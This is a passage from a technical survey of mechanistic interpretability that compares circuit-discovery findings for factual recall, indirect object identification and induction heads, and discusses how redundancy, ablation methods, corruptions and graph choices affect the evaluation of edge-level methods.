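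Five MLP layers have ten connections among them. An edge-level method could correctly identify all ten without explaining anything about the lookup, because the lookup is computed inside the layers. Edges may be too coarse a unit for this part of factual recall.

### Mechanisms that add up

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied the same model on 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations and gave a different account of how it produces the answer. They split each head's direct effect on the logits into a part from the subject's tokens and a part from the relation's. In *subject heads*, the subject part supports the right answer more than ten times as strongly as the relation part. *Relation heads* show the reverse, and *mixed heads* fall in between. The MLP layers at the last position are a fourth mechanism.

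Take the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Head 22.17 is a subject head that recognises basketball players. It attends strongly to Jordan's name and raises "basketball", and it attends there even when the prompt asks for something else, such as his country. The most important relation head attends to "plays the sport of" and raises sports and other things one can play. "Soccer", "tennis" and "football" all come ahead of "basketball", which is 31st on its list. The MLP layers also raise sports in general, with wrestling, squash and skiing near the top. Head 22.15 is a mixed head, and its contributions to three tokens look like this:

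| Token | From the subject | From the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 0.397 | 1.026 | 1.427 |
| games | about 0.27 | 1.082 | 1.354 |
| sports | 0.344 | 0.990 | 1.340 |

The subject's contribution to "games" is the total minus the relation's contribution. The relation's tokens alone would put "games" first. The subject's tokens alone would put "basketball" first, but only 0.04 ahead of "football". Together they put "basketball" first because it is the one answer that both strongly support.

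Chughtai and colleagues call a computation *additive* when several components each raise the score of the right answer, their outputs differ in kind, and the sum favours the right answer even if a single component does not. They compare it to testing whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the score for "yes" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is a multiple of 3, and the score for "no" is always 1.5. "Yes" therefore wins only when both circuits contribute, which is the correct result for every number.

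Across the dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%, leaving aside several components that lower it. To check that each mechanism matters, Chughtai and colleagues cut only its direct path to the logits, which was meant to avoid the kind of compensation seen in IOI. On the sports prompts, the loss rose by 17% without the subject heads, 254% without the relation heads, 346% without the mixed heads and 483% without the MLP layers. On prompts asking for a landmark's country, the relation heads mattered most, and removing them raised the loss by 710%. On prompts about the main nutrient in a food, removing them raised it by only 11%. Even within one model, a circuit found for one relation is therefore a poor reference for judging a method's results on another.

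These results seem to conflict with the sports circuit, which kept a linear map from a single head and lost only two points of accuracy. Head 16.20 appears in both accounts, as one of the subject heads for sports. The remaining difference probably comes from what each study measured. The sports circuit only had to rank three sports, and its corrupted prompts changed the athlete but kept "plays the sport of". A component that raises the scores of all three sports equally can't affect that ranking. Chughtai and colleagues found that swapping the top relation heads' outputs between athletes did no harm on average. If a test corrupts only the subject, the tester should therefore expect a method to leave out relation heads and shouldn't count that as an error.

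The classes also change with model size. In the larger Pythia 6.9B, relation heads often favoured the right sport while attending only to the relation, apparently because an earlier head had already moved information about the athlete to the word "sport". When the researchers blocked attention from the relation's tokens to the subject's, one such head went back to favouring the same sports for every athlete.

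### Knowledge circuits

The most direct attempt at a list of edges is by Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*. They worked mainly with GPT-2 medium and large, and did preliminary experiments on TinyLLaMA, a small model with a more recent architecture. Using the automated search of Conmy and colleagues, they went through the graph edge by edge, set each edge to zero, and computed

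$$S(e) = \log p_G(o \mid s, r) - \log p_{G \setminus e}(o \mid s, r),$$

where $o$ is the right answer for subject $s$ and relation $r$, $G$ is the current graph and $G \setminus e$ is the same graph without the edge. If $S(e)$ fell below a threshold, they removed the edge for good. They tried thresholds of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005, and built one circuit for each of 14 types of knowledge, which took one to two days per type on GPT-2 medium.

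The circuits in GPT-2 medium have between 92 and 573 edges. With one input per head, the model has about 81,000 edges, so even the largest circuit contains fewer than 1% of them. Yao and colleagues give a looser bound, describing the circuits as less than 10% of the model.

To score a circuit, they ran it alone and checked how often the right answer was among its top ten tokens. They call this completeness, though in the terms used for the IOI circuit it is closer to faithfulness. On the facts used to build the circuits, the average was 0.73, compared with 0.98 for the full model. On held-out facts, it was 0.47 for the circuits and 0.44 for the full model, while random circuits of the same size scored zero. The averages hide large differences between types:

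| Type of knowledge | Edges | Circuit, facts used to build it | Full model, held-out facts | Circuit, held-out facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language of a country | 329 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Country of a landmark | 278 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Native language of a person | 92 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Capital city | 451 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Colour inside a fruit | 433 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.13 |

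On five of the 14 types, the circuit beat the full model on held-out facts. Yao and colleagues suggest that noise from other components had been lowering the full model's performance. A simpler explanation is that the search always removes edges that lower the right answer's probability, because their $S(e)$ is negative. Without such edges, which resemble those of IOI's negative name movers, a circuit can outscore the full model. The capital-city circuit matches the full model on held-out facts only because both fail completely.

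The circuits are still informative about individual facts. For "The official language of France is", the circuit in GPT-2 medium has edges from heads 14.7, 14.13 and 15.0 into the MLP in layer 17, after which "French" becomes the top token. Head 14.13 attends to the relation and outputs words such as "language". Head 14.7 attends to "France", and its output already contains "French", which fits the idea of extraction. Another relation head, 7.14, feeds into 14.7, and Yao and colleagues suspect that it activates 14.7. However, the answer rises gradually through the early and middle layers, whereas they expected it to rise mainly in the late layers, based on Geva and colleagues' account. In TinyLLaMA the rise is steeper, and fewer heads have a recognisable role.

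These circuits are a weak reference for evaluating other methods, because an automated search produced them and manual analysis checked only a few of their components. High edge overlap with them shows that a new method agrees with one search algorithm under zero ablation, but the method's account of the model may still be wrong.

### More than one path to the same fact

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, raise the more basic difficulty that a single fact may have several sufficient circuits. They studied subject enrichment in Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), using 2,000 prompts per model. Their unit of analysis is a whole layer, attention and MLP together, acting on the subject's tokens. They define a *path* as a set of layers that is enough to produce the right answer, and call it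 *minimal* if removing any one of those layers loses the answer, so a minimal path is not necessarily the shortest.

*Lock* is one of two operations used to find paths. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", it copies the state of "Angela Merkel" after a given layer into all higher layers. If the model still answers "German", the subject needs no processing beyond that layer. The earliest such layer averaged 4.61 in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen.

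*Isolate* then tests which earlier layers are needed. The first chosen layer receives the original embedding of "Angela Merkel", and each later chosen layer receives the output of the one before. All skipped layers receive activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English". If the model still outputs "German", the skipped layers are not needed. The search starts from the embedding and jumps to the highest layer that preserves the answer, then repeats from there. In the paper's example, jumping from the embedding to layer 5 fails, jumping to layer 4 works, and the next jump reaches layer 8.

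The resulting paths averaged 5.91 steps in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, counting the embedding as a step. A single layer was usually not enough. The title's term "non-contiguous" fits Qwen better than Llama, since 78.6% of Qwen's paths skip at least one layer, compared with 33.1% of Llama's. The other two-thirds of Llama's paths use every layer up to the point where the fact is available.

Hochman and colleagues then searched again, allowing the path to end later than the earliest sufficient layer. They found a different path for 80.1% of prompts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternatives were longer, at 9.47 and 10.47 steps, and ended much deeper, around layers 14 and 18. For about a third of prompts, joining the start of one path to the end of the other produced a third path that worked. The search is greedy and tries only two end points, so more working paths may well exist.

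Two methods could therefore return different layers for the same fact and both pass a faithfulness test. But Hochman and colleagues caution that although the alternative paths work under intervention, the model may not use them when it runs normally. They might be leftovers from training. So the existence of another path isn't enough to excuse a method that misses the one the model normally takes. The depth of the alternative paths also depends on the intervention. When the researchers gave skipped layers the most recent path state instead of activations about Bill Gates, the paths' lengths hardly changed, but the paths ended about three to four layers later.

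### Where edits work

One might hope to settle these disagreements by changing a fact. If editing a certain layer changes what the model recalls, that layer would seem to be where the fact was. Meng and colleagues argued this way, using a method they call ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP layer as a memory that returns a value vector for each key vector. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME computes a key $k_*$ from the layer's activations at the subject's last token and searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". It then makes the change

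$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1} k_*)^T,$$

where $C$ records how keys vary in ordinary text and $\Lambda$ is chosen so that $\hat{W} k_* = v_*$. This inserts the new pair while disturbing the others as little as possible.

Meng and colleagues tested their editing method on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL. After editing, the new answer was more probable than the old one for nearly every edited statement and for 96.4% of paraphrases. Answers about related subjects were correct in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before editing. Edits generalised best around layer 18, within the range that causal tracing had identified, and the researchers took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

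Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, object that a successful edit at a traced location doesn't show that edits work better where the tracing effect is stronger, that the edit has to be made there, or that no other location would be better. Their experiments found that the best locations to edit often differ from those that localisation identifies. This is less surprising given Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle layer can store a given fact. If that is right, a successful edit shows that a layer can hold the fact, but not that it held the fact before the edit.

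Yao and colleagues suggest another explanation, that an edit adds a signal to the circuit and may leave the stored fact unchanged. In one of their examples, an attention head in GPT-2 medium copied the word "controller" from the prompt. After a ROME edit, the head extracted the inserted answer, "Intel", from that position. Fine-tuning the first layer instead wrote "Intel" so strongly that it dominated everything in the later layers. After either edit, the model also gave "Intel" as the creator of Windows Server.

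Hochman and colleagues propose that an edit works when it changes a stage that the subject's representation must pass through, whether or not the knowledge is stored there. Bau Lab's *Factual Association*, a page of course material, places more emphasis on the number of parameters and layers involved in recall, which would explain why a local edit can leave part of the association unchanged. All of these explanations allow an edit to succeed at a node that did not supply the fact in the original model. Successful editing therefore can't substitute for the missing ground truth, much less confirm individual edges.

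## Measuring how distributed a circuit is

Researchers usually describe IOI and factual recall as distributed, and therefore expect both to be harder for edge-level methods than induction is. But the word covers three situations, and ablation has different effects in each. In the strict sense of *distributed*, many components each make a small contribution and the behaviour comes from their sum, as in the additive mechanisms of factual recall. Components may instead be *redundant*, meaning that several supply the same thing and fewer would be enough. Or the model may have *backup components*, which contribute little until another component fails, as with some IOI heads when the name movers are removed.

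### Two toy models

Two small models make the differences concrete. In the *sum model*, ten heads each add 0.4 to the logit difference $D$ on the clean prompt and nothing on the corrupted one:

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{10} h_i, \qquad h_i = 0.4 \text{ (clean) or } 0 \text{ (corrupted)}.$$

In the *saturating model*, two heads write $a$ and $b$, and a later component passes on their sum only up to a ceiling of 4:

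$$D = \min(4,\; a + b), \qquad a = b = 4 \text{ (clean) or } 0 \text{ (corrupted)}.$$

Ablating a head here means giving it its corrupted value.

| Intervention | Sum model | Saturating model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Ablate one head | 3.6 | 4 |
| Ablate all heads | 0 | 0 |
| Restore one clean head in the corrupted run | 0.4 | 4 |

In the sum model, each ablation lowers the logit difference by 10%, and the ten effects add up to the effect of ablating all ten heads together. Testing the heads one by one will find all of them, as long as the measurement can detect a change of 0.4. In the saturating model, ablating either head changes nothing, because the other reaches the ceiling on its own. Testing heads one at a time would therefore rank both the same as heads that play no part.

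To tell the two apart, compare the separate effects with the joint effect. If $E_i$ is the drop from ablating head $i$ alone, and $E_{\text{all}}$ is the drop from ablating all the heads together, then

$$R = \frac{\sum_i E_i}{E_{\text{all}}}$$

is 1 in the sum model and 0 in the saturating model. It can also be above 1. If a later component needs both of its inputs, ablating either one removes the whole effect, and $R$ is 2.

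In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) define the same three patterns as logic gates at the component that receives the edges. An ADDER gate sums its inputs, an OR gate works if any input is present, and an AND gate needs all of them. They sorted edges that GPT-2 small uses for IOI into the three types, then removed one or two edges into the same receiver. At ADDER gates, removing two edges did much more damage than removing one. At AND gates, removing a second edge made little difference, because removing the first had already disabled the gate. At OR gates, removing a single edge had little effect.

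That last result follows partly from how they labelled edges. An edge counted as OR when restoring it in the corrupted run revealed it but corrupting it in the clean run did not. Their comparison with the published IOI circuit is more informative. Edges into an OR gate came almost entirely from heads with the same function, while edges into an AND gate typically came from heads with different functions.

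A backup is easy to confuse with the saturating model if one measures only the final output. Suppose head A writes the full 4, and head B writes 0 while A works but 4 when A is ablated. Ablating either head alone leaves the final output unchanged, and ablating both removes the answer, as in the saturating model. In the saturating model, however, B writes 4 on a clean run whether or not A is present. Copying B's clean output into the corrupted run therefore restores the answer in the saturating model but has no effect if B is a backup. The distinction matters when scoring a method, because a method that leaves out a backup still describes the normal computation correctly, unlike one that leaves out half of a redundant pair.

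The sum model can also look redundant if one measures accuracy, because it still prefers the right answer after losing nine of its ten heads. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports a real case in models that process images as well as text. In Qwen-VL 7B, the study ablated 21 heads that favour the model's prior knowledge over the image. Of the predictions that changed, 85.5% could not be changed by ablating any one head. The study treats this as redundancy, but ablating single heads still reduced the prior answer's margin by 0.2 to 1.7 points, which fits the sum model better. In PaliGemma 3B, the share was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

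### Why the harder circuits should be more distributed

The simplest form of induction needs two heads, while the published IOI circuit has 26. The IOI circuit is larger partly because it carries out more steps, and induction heads contribute only to detecting the repeated name. Most of its steps also involve several similar heads, which may add their outputs together or replace one another.

The IOI circuit also carries the same signal through both duplicate-token heads and induction heads, so later heads may still get it if one route fails. Some heads lower the answer's logit, which hides part of the other heads' effect. Suppose two helpful heads each add 3 to the logit, and an opposing head subtracts a third of their total, leaving 4. Ablating one helpful head also halves the opposition, so the logit falls by 2 rather than 3.

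In factual recall, the lookup spreads over several MLP layers, and several kinds of attention heads then add to the answer. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) found that in a circuit for capital cities, most connections in the upper layers run from MLP layers to attention heads. This fits the idea that MLP layers look up the fact and attention heads then extract it, so a study of attention heads alone will miss much of the circuit.

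However, not all of these reasons make a behaviour harder to break. A chain of ten steps with one head each has ten heads, but ablating any one of them stops it. Extra steps make a circuit larger but also add places where it can fail. Only extra heads within a step, or parallel routes around it, increase the number of ablations needed. IOI could therefore use many more heads than induction and still be easier to break.

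### Counting the heads needed to break a behaviour

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared all three behaviours in two families of open models. For each, it ablated heads in greedy order and counted how many it took to cause 80% of the possible damage. One set of factual prompts covered facts that every model in a family could recall, and the other covered all the facts that the particular model could recall.

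| Model | IOI | Induction | Shared facts | Model's own facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 | 36 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

In the two larger Pythia models, shared facts look highly distributed, as expected, but IOI looks the least distributed of the three behaviours, well below induction. If the figures are right, IOI may have a narrow step, because the count measures how easily a behaviour breaks, not how many heads take part. A low count also doesn't rule out redundancy. The saturating model would score only 2, compared with 8 for the sum model.

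A more basic problem with the IOI figures is that the Pythia models hardly showed the behaviour. Their average logit differences were 0.41 and 0.55, or odds of about 1.5 to 1 and 1.7 to 1 in favour of the right name. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) reports a logit difference of 4.00 in Pythia 1B, or odds of about 55 to 1, and the model preferred the right name on 99.8% of prompts. Since the models are similar in size, the prompts or the set-up probably explain the gap. In Venkatesh's test of Pythia-1.4B, 80% damage is a loss of only 0.33 in logit difference, which would be 8% of the total in Xu's test.

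With this stronger baseline, Xu found two groups of heads whose ablation breaks IOI in Pythia 1B. Ablating the model's previous-token heads, which lie in layers 1 to 7, lowered accuracy by 82 percentage points. Ablating ten later heads, chosen because they attend to names as name movers and S-inhibition heads do, lowered the logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47. The two groups look like successive steps that the model needs, since ablating just one should do little harm if the other could replace it. Xu instead describes the later heads as a redundant pathway.

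Comparing counts across tasks is also difficult because Venkatesh measured damage by logit difference for IOI, by loss for induction and by accuracy for facts. These measures give different counts even in the sum model. Removing eight heads eliminates 80% of the logit difference, but with two candidate answers, all ten must be removed to do 80% of the damage to loss or accuracy. Xu found a much larger discrepancy between logit difference and accuracy in OLMoE 1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Ablating five S-inhibition heads reduced the IOI logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95 but hardly changed accuracy.

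The order of removal differed as well. For IOI, Venkatesh scored each head by ablating it alone on 20 sentences. Redundant heads score close to zero this way, so they can end up near the bottom of the list and make the count too high. For induction, the score was how strongly a head attends to the token it should copy. That ordering gives no priority to previous-token heads, even though induction depends on them, and it can rank a head that attends strongly but has little effect above one that has more. A better ordering might break induction with far fewer than 22 ablations.

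The counts for factual recall also depend heavily on which facts are tested. Pythia-6.9B needed 93 ablations on the 84 facts it shares with the smaller models but only 4 on all 357 facts that it knows, so no single number describes factual recall in this model. Venkatesh attributes the difference to the shared facts being easier. Pythia-160M's count of 135 hardly measures a circuit either, because the model has only 144 heads.

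Whether induction becomes more distributed with scale depends on whether we count the heads that must be ablated or measure them as a share of all heads. Induction takes 22 ablations in Pythia-1.4B and 28 in Pythia-6.9B, and Venkatesh concludes from this that it becomes more distributed as models grow. But the smaller model has 384 heads and the larger one has 1,024, so the share needed falls from about 6% to 3%.

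### What grouped-query attention changes

Venkatesh attributes the low counts in Qwen2.5 to its *grouped-query attention*, in which several query heads share one key-value head to save memory. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, has 28 query heads per layer but only four key-value heads, so seven query heads share each key-value head.

Ablating a shared value therefore disrupts six or seven query heads at once, depending on the model, but counts as one ablation. In the results, the top five IOI heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, heads 6 to 10 of layer 0, all share one key-value head, so ablation counts in Qwen are not comparable with those in Pythia. Six ablations in Qwen2.5-7B could have affected between 7 and 42 query heads, depending on how many of the six ablations shared a key-value head. Each query head still has its own attention weights and output, so a tester can ablate the outputs separately to see whether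 one head or the whole group is responsible for the behaviour.

The location of the damage is another reason for doubt. In the two larger Qwen models, the decisive ablation is in layer 0, which processes the input before any other layer, so the ablation may simply break the model. In each of these models, the same key-value head ranks first for both IOI and factual recall, although the tasks have little in common. Venkatesh's control was a random head from a middle layer, which can't rule out general damage from layer 0.

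Other studies show that this problem can be serious. In OLMo 1B, Xu ablated random sets of five layer-0 heads on a task that asks for the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week. Accuracy fell by an average of 57.5 points from a baseline of 80.5%. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by their importance for copying a repeated sequence of words, and four of the top five were in the first two layers. Ablating these heads hurt copying far more than ablating random ones. Yet in the larger of two runs, it did not hurt copying significantly more than unrelated arithmetic (p = 0.274).

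Qwen2.5-1.5B provides some evidence against a purely general breakdown. The ablation changed its IOI logit difference from 1.37 to −1.03, so the wrong name ended up with the higher logit. General damage might be expected to bring the difference closer to zero. But a damaged model could also repeat a name that appears twice in the prompt, so the result doesn't rule out a general breakdown.

The paper also contradicts itself about Qwen2.5-0.5B. Its table lists one ablation for factual recall, but part of its text gives eight and uses that figure to argue for a sudden transition between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. Isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require models that differ only in whether they use it. For now, the finding is a good reason to record a model's attention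 type when comparing circuits, but not to assume that grouped-query attention makes circuits simpler.

### How redundant induction is

Venkatesh's counts of 22 and 28 for induction seem to conflict with *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), which found only a few heads. Xu screened three models with about 1 billion active parameters for heads that attend at least 50 times more than average to the token that induction should copy. Three heads met this threshold in Pythia 1B, three in OLMo 1B and four in OLMoE. Ablating them removed at least 94% of each model's accuracy on an induction test. Reducing accuracy to zero required ablating 11 heads in both Pythia 1B and the smaller Pythia 410M.

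However, the models' accuracy on this test was only 1% to 5% before ablation, because they had to find one repeated pair of random tokens in a sequence of 256. When accuracy is this low, random ablations can also have large effects. In Pythia 1B, ablating one random set of control heads raised accuracy from 4% to 36%, while ablating eight other sets gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28.3%.

In the sum model, the same circuit could produce either a low or a high count. Suppose some third token wins whenever the logit difference falls below 3.5. Removing two heads is then enough to bring accuracy to zero. If the right answer instead wins with any positive difference, all ten heads must be removed before accuracy reaches zero. The wider the margin by which a model succeeds, the more heads it will seem to depend on. Venkatesh's larger Pythia models succeeded by a wide margin, with a loss more than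 5 nats (units of log-probability) better than chance.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used an easier test with less extreme results. Each prompt contained 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and Wang measured how much better GPT-2 small predicted the second block than the first. Fixing the outputs of the model's five known induction heads at their average values removed 60.8% of this improvement. Wang had also grouped heads by how well the directions they write in match the directions that other heads read. Ablating the group of 30 heads that contained all five induction heads removed 94.7% of the improvement, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups with the same number of heads in each layer.

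Most of the other 25 heads had almost no effect individually, which suggests redundancy. But the group was identified from connections between heads, so it may include heads that supply input to the induction heads as well as heads that can replace them. Ablating the whole group doesn't distinguish between these roles.

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a similar result on a task of recognising repeated patterns. Ablating one induction head had little effect, but ablating more than three effectively disabled the ability. We would expect performance to stay flat and then fall steeply if the heads can compensate for one another, or if their contributions add up but the metric has a threshold.

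The clearest evidence on redundancy comes from a two-layer transformer that Singh and colleagues trained to match images with labels given earlier in the sequence. All eight heads in the second layer behaved at least partly as induction heads, but ablating any one of them except the strongest had almost no effect. The researchers then tested single heads by ablating the other seven. The model reached about 98% accuracy with only the strongest head, and about the same with only the other seven, compared with 99.99% for the full model. Several weaker heads also did well alone. Ablating heads only one at a time would have suggested that most of them were irrelevant.

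Singh and colleagues call the heads both additive and redundant. The two descriptions are compatible because the heads' outputs can add together while the later heads improve accuracy only slightly, since it can't exceed 100%.

The connections were redundant too. The first layer had three previous-token heads, and each was enough to give at least one of the strongest induction heads better-than-chance accuracy. With three heads feeding up to eight induction heads, as many as 24 connections could serve the same function as the single key connection in the minimal induction circuit. Removing any one of them might change very little. Redundancy can therefore be a problem for an edge-level method even on its easiest target, and success on a hand-built induction circuit with one head of each type doesn't show that the method can handle redundancy.

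### Matching the measure to the question

Ablating a component or edge alone and measuring the effect on the logit difference tests whether it matters when the model runs normally. A small, repeatable effect is evidence that it contributes, but the lack of an effect is not evidence that it is irrelevant, since ablating either head of the saturating model alone would also have no effect.

Comparing the effects of ablating components together and separately can reveal redundancy. In Xu's study, a small model had to retrieve a code word from earlier in its text. Ablating four heads together lowered accuracy from 0.843 to 0.151. Ablating them one at a time lowered it by 0.012, 0.036, 0.071 and 0.247, so $R$ is 0.53, about halfway between the two toy models. Some of the shortfall from 1 may come from using accuracy, so logit differences are a better basis for calculating $R$. For an edge-level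 method, the natural groups are edges that enter the same receiver, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment. If $R$ is well below 1, comparing each component's output before and after ablating the others will show whether it is a backup.

Circuit size is better measured by the number of edges needed to reproduce the behaviour, which depends on how closely the circuit must match the model. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared a normally trained model with an adversarially trained one on IOI. The normal model needed 4,000 edges to reach 90% faithfulness and 16,000 to reach 95%, while the adversarially trained model needed 1,000 and 2,000. The two models needed the same number of edges at 80–85%, and the normal model needed fewer at 70%. Either model could therefore appear to have the smaller circuit at a single threshold, so a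 tester should report the whole curve of faithfulness against edge count.

Counting how many components must be ablated before a behaviour fails is useful for finding bottlenecks, provided that the model performs the task well and the study controls for general damage. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating the five most important heads for a set of school maths problems cut Llama-3.1-8B's score on them by about 40%, but its general performance by only 1%. Ablating five random heads cut the maths score by about 6%. These controls support the claim that the five heads matter particularly for maths, but not that they do the maths alone, because many other heads could take part without being a bottleneck.

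## Choosing the graph, the contrast prompts and the ablation

The same circuit can score well or badly depending on choices the tester makes before running any method. The tester must decide which components and connections make up the graph, which information the corrupted prompts leave out, and what value replaces an ablated edge. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies on six such choices and found that no two had made the same set of choices.

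### Heads, MLP layers and their inputs

Splitting each head's input into query, key and value nearly triples the number of edges in GPT-2 small, so a method that tests edges one by one takes correspondingly longer. The added detail is worth the extra time for IOI, because the S-inhibition heads act on the name movers' queries. Whole heads are enough if the goal is only to find which components communicate.

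The MLP layers can be separate nodes or part of the paths between heads. Wang and colleagues made them part of the paths for IOI because, as Miller and colleagues explain, they expected a task that only moves information between tokens to need only attention. If a signal runs from one head through an MLP layer to another head, their graph has one edge for it, and a graph with MLP nodes has two. A tester who compares the two edge lists will count one missed edge and two false ones, although both lists describe the same route. For factual recall, the MLP layers have to be nodes, since much of the lookup happens there.

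### Separate edges for each token position

Most automated methods make one decision per edge and apply it at every token position. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe two ways this can misrank edges. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another totals zero, so it ranks below edges that hardly matter. An edge with small effects at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

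Both problems occur on IOI in GPT-2 small. Ranking edges with and without cancellation between positions changed 17.1% of the top 1%, whereas applying one ranking method to different subsets of the prompts changed only 3.9%. For the second problem, the corresponding figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

Their solution extends *edge attribution patching*, which estimates the effect of patching an edge from $u$ to $v$ instead of measuring it:

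$$\text{effect} \approx (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_{x_v} m.$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the sender's clean and corrupted outputs, $m$ is the metric, and the gradient gives the metric's response to a small change in the receiver's input. The formula only covers edges within one position. Information crosses between positions inside attention heads, so position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) adds edges there. For a head at position $i$ that reads from position $j$, it corrupts one value, key or query, computes the head's new output, and multiplies the change by the gradient of the metric with respect to that output. Corrupting the value changes a single term in the head's sum:

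$$\Delta z_i = A_{ij}\, W_O\, (v'_j - v_j).$$

Corrupting the key changes the score for that pair of positions, and the softmax then changes all of the head's attention weights at position $i$. When PEAP corrupts the query, it changes only the query's product with that one key.

Haklay and colleagues first tested this on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the model should give a later year. In GPT-2 small, position-aware circuits were as faithful as circuits with shared edges but used "orders-of-magnitude fewer edges". On IOI, in both GPT-2 small and Llama 3 8B, position-aware circuits also reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes, where faithfulness was how often the circuit's top token matched the model's. Part of the gain comes from how edges are counted, because keeping a shared edge means keeping it at every position.

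The disadvantage is a much larger graph, with about 593,000 edges in GPT-2 small and 25.7 million in Llama 3 8B for IOI sentences that name the indirect object first. The prompts also have to line up, so if they vary in length, a *schema* divides each one into the same sequence of labelled spans, and PEAP adds up the scores within each span. The spans must always come in the same order, so the two name orders in IOI needed separate schemas. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could write schemas that worked about as well as human ones if it was also given information about which tokens most influenced the model under study. For factual recall, a sensible schema would give the subject's last token its own span.

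### What each corrupted prompt removes

A patching test can detect a component only if the component's output differs between the clean and corrupted prompts. The table shows what several corruptions change in the prompts "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and "Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

| Corruption | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| IOI: three unrelated names | The names, and whether any name repeats | A name should come next |
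| IOI: "Mary gave" for "John gave" | Which name repeats and where it first appeared | Some name repeats |
| IOI: "John and Mary" for "Mary and John" | Where the repeated name first appeared | Which name repeats, and the answer |
| IOI: two new names in the same pattern | The names | Some name repeats, and where it first appeared |
| Fact: an athlete from another sport | The subject and the answer | The request for a sport |
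| Fact: noise added to "Michael Jordan" | Much of the subject's identity | The request for a sport |
| Fact: "was born in the country of" | The relation and the answer | The subject |

With the corruption in the last row, every edge within the lookup would have an effect of exactly zero. A transformer can't use later words when it processes earlier ones, so everything it computes at "Jordan" is identical in the two prompts. Changing the athlete reveals those edges but hides the heads that promote sports in general, so a tester who wants to find both parts of the circuit needs both corruptions.

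Replacing an activation with its average preserves information that all the averaged prompts share. The early version of the IOI study missed the duplicate-token heads because it averaged over sentences that all repeat a name.

The corrupted prompt also helps to define the task. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out that if the corruption swaps a name for a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name. They therefore fix the corrupted versions of every prompt in advance.

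Changing the corruption can change the size of the circuit found without revealing a different mechanism. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) tested several corruptions on protein language models that detect repeated sequences. The circuits differed in size but had a common core, and some small circuits remained faithful under corruptions that usually produced larger ones. Circuit sizes are therefore hard to compare between studies that used different corruptions, even if the studies agree on the mechanism.

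### Zeros, averages and corrupted values

Zero ablation removes everything a component writes, including information that is the same for every prompt. Wang and colleagues found its results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant. Miller and colleagues still recommend it to anyone who wants the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that decides a name should come next. Replacing outputs with their averages over three-name prompts leaves that mechanism out of the circuit.

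An average may be a vector that the model never produces. Patching uses real outputs from a corrupted prompt, but they carry information about that prompt. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses averages anyway, partly because they gave much more complete circuits than patching did.

The choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues showed this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so its workings are fully known. One program outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its attention heads uses only the tokens' positions from the input. Positions don't change between the clean and corrupted prompts, so corrupting the edge from the input to this head has no effect, while setting it to zero breaks the program.

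Conmy and colleagues had included that edge in their answer key, which was right for zero ablation. But the three search methods they tested used corrupted values or approximated their effect, and two of them ablated nodes, not edges. All three seemed to miss part of the circuit, but the test had caused these errors. Once Miller and colleagues changed the answer key to match corrupted values and made all the methods work on edges, each method recovered the circuit perfectly. The same happened with a second program.

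### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which replacing a component's output can do damage. *Deletion* removes information the model needed. *Spoofing* adds information that is wrong or inconsistent with the rest of the model's activations. Only deletion measures what the component contributed, so they replace the output of component $A$ with the constant that does the least damage:

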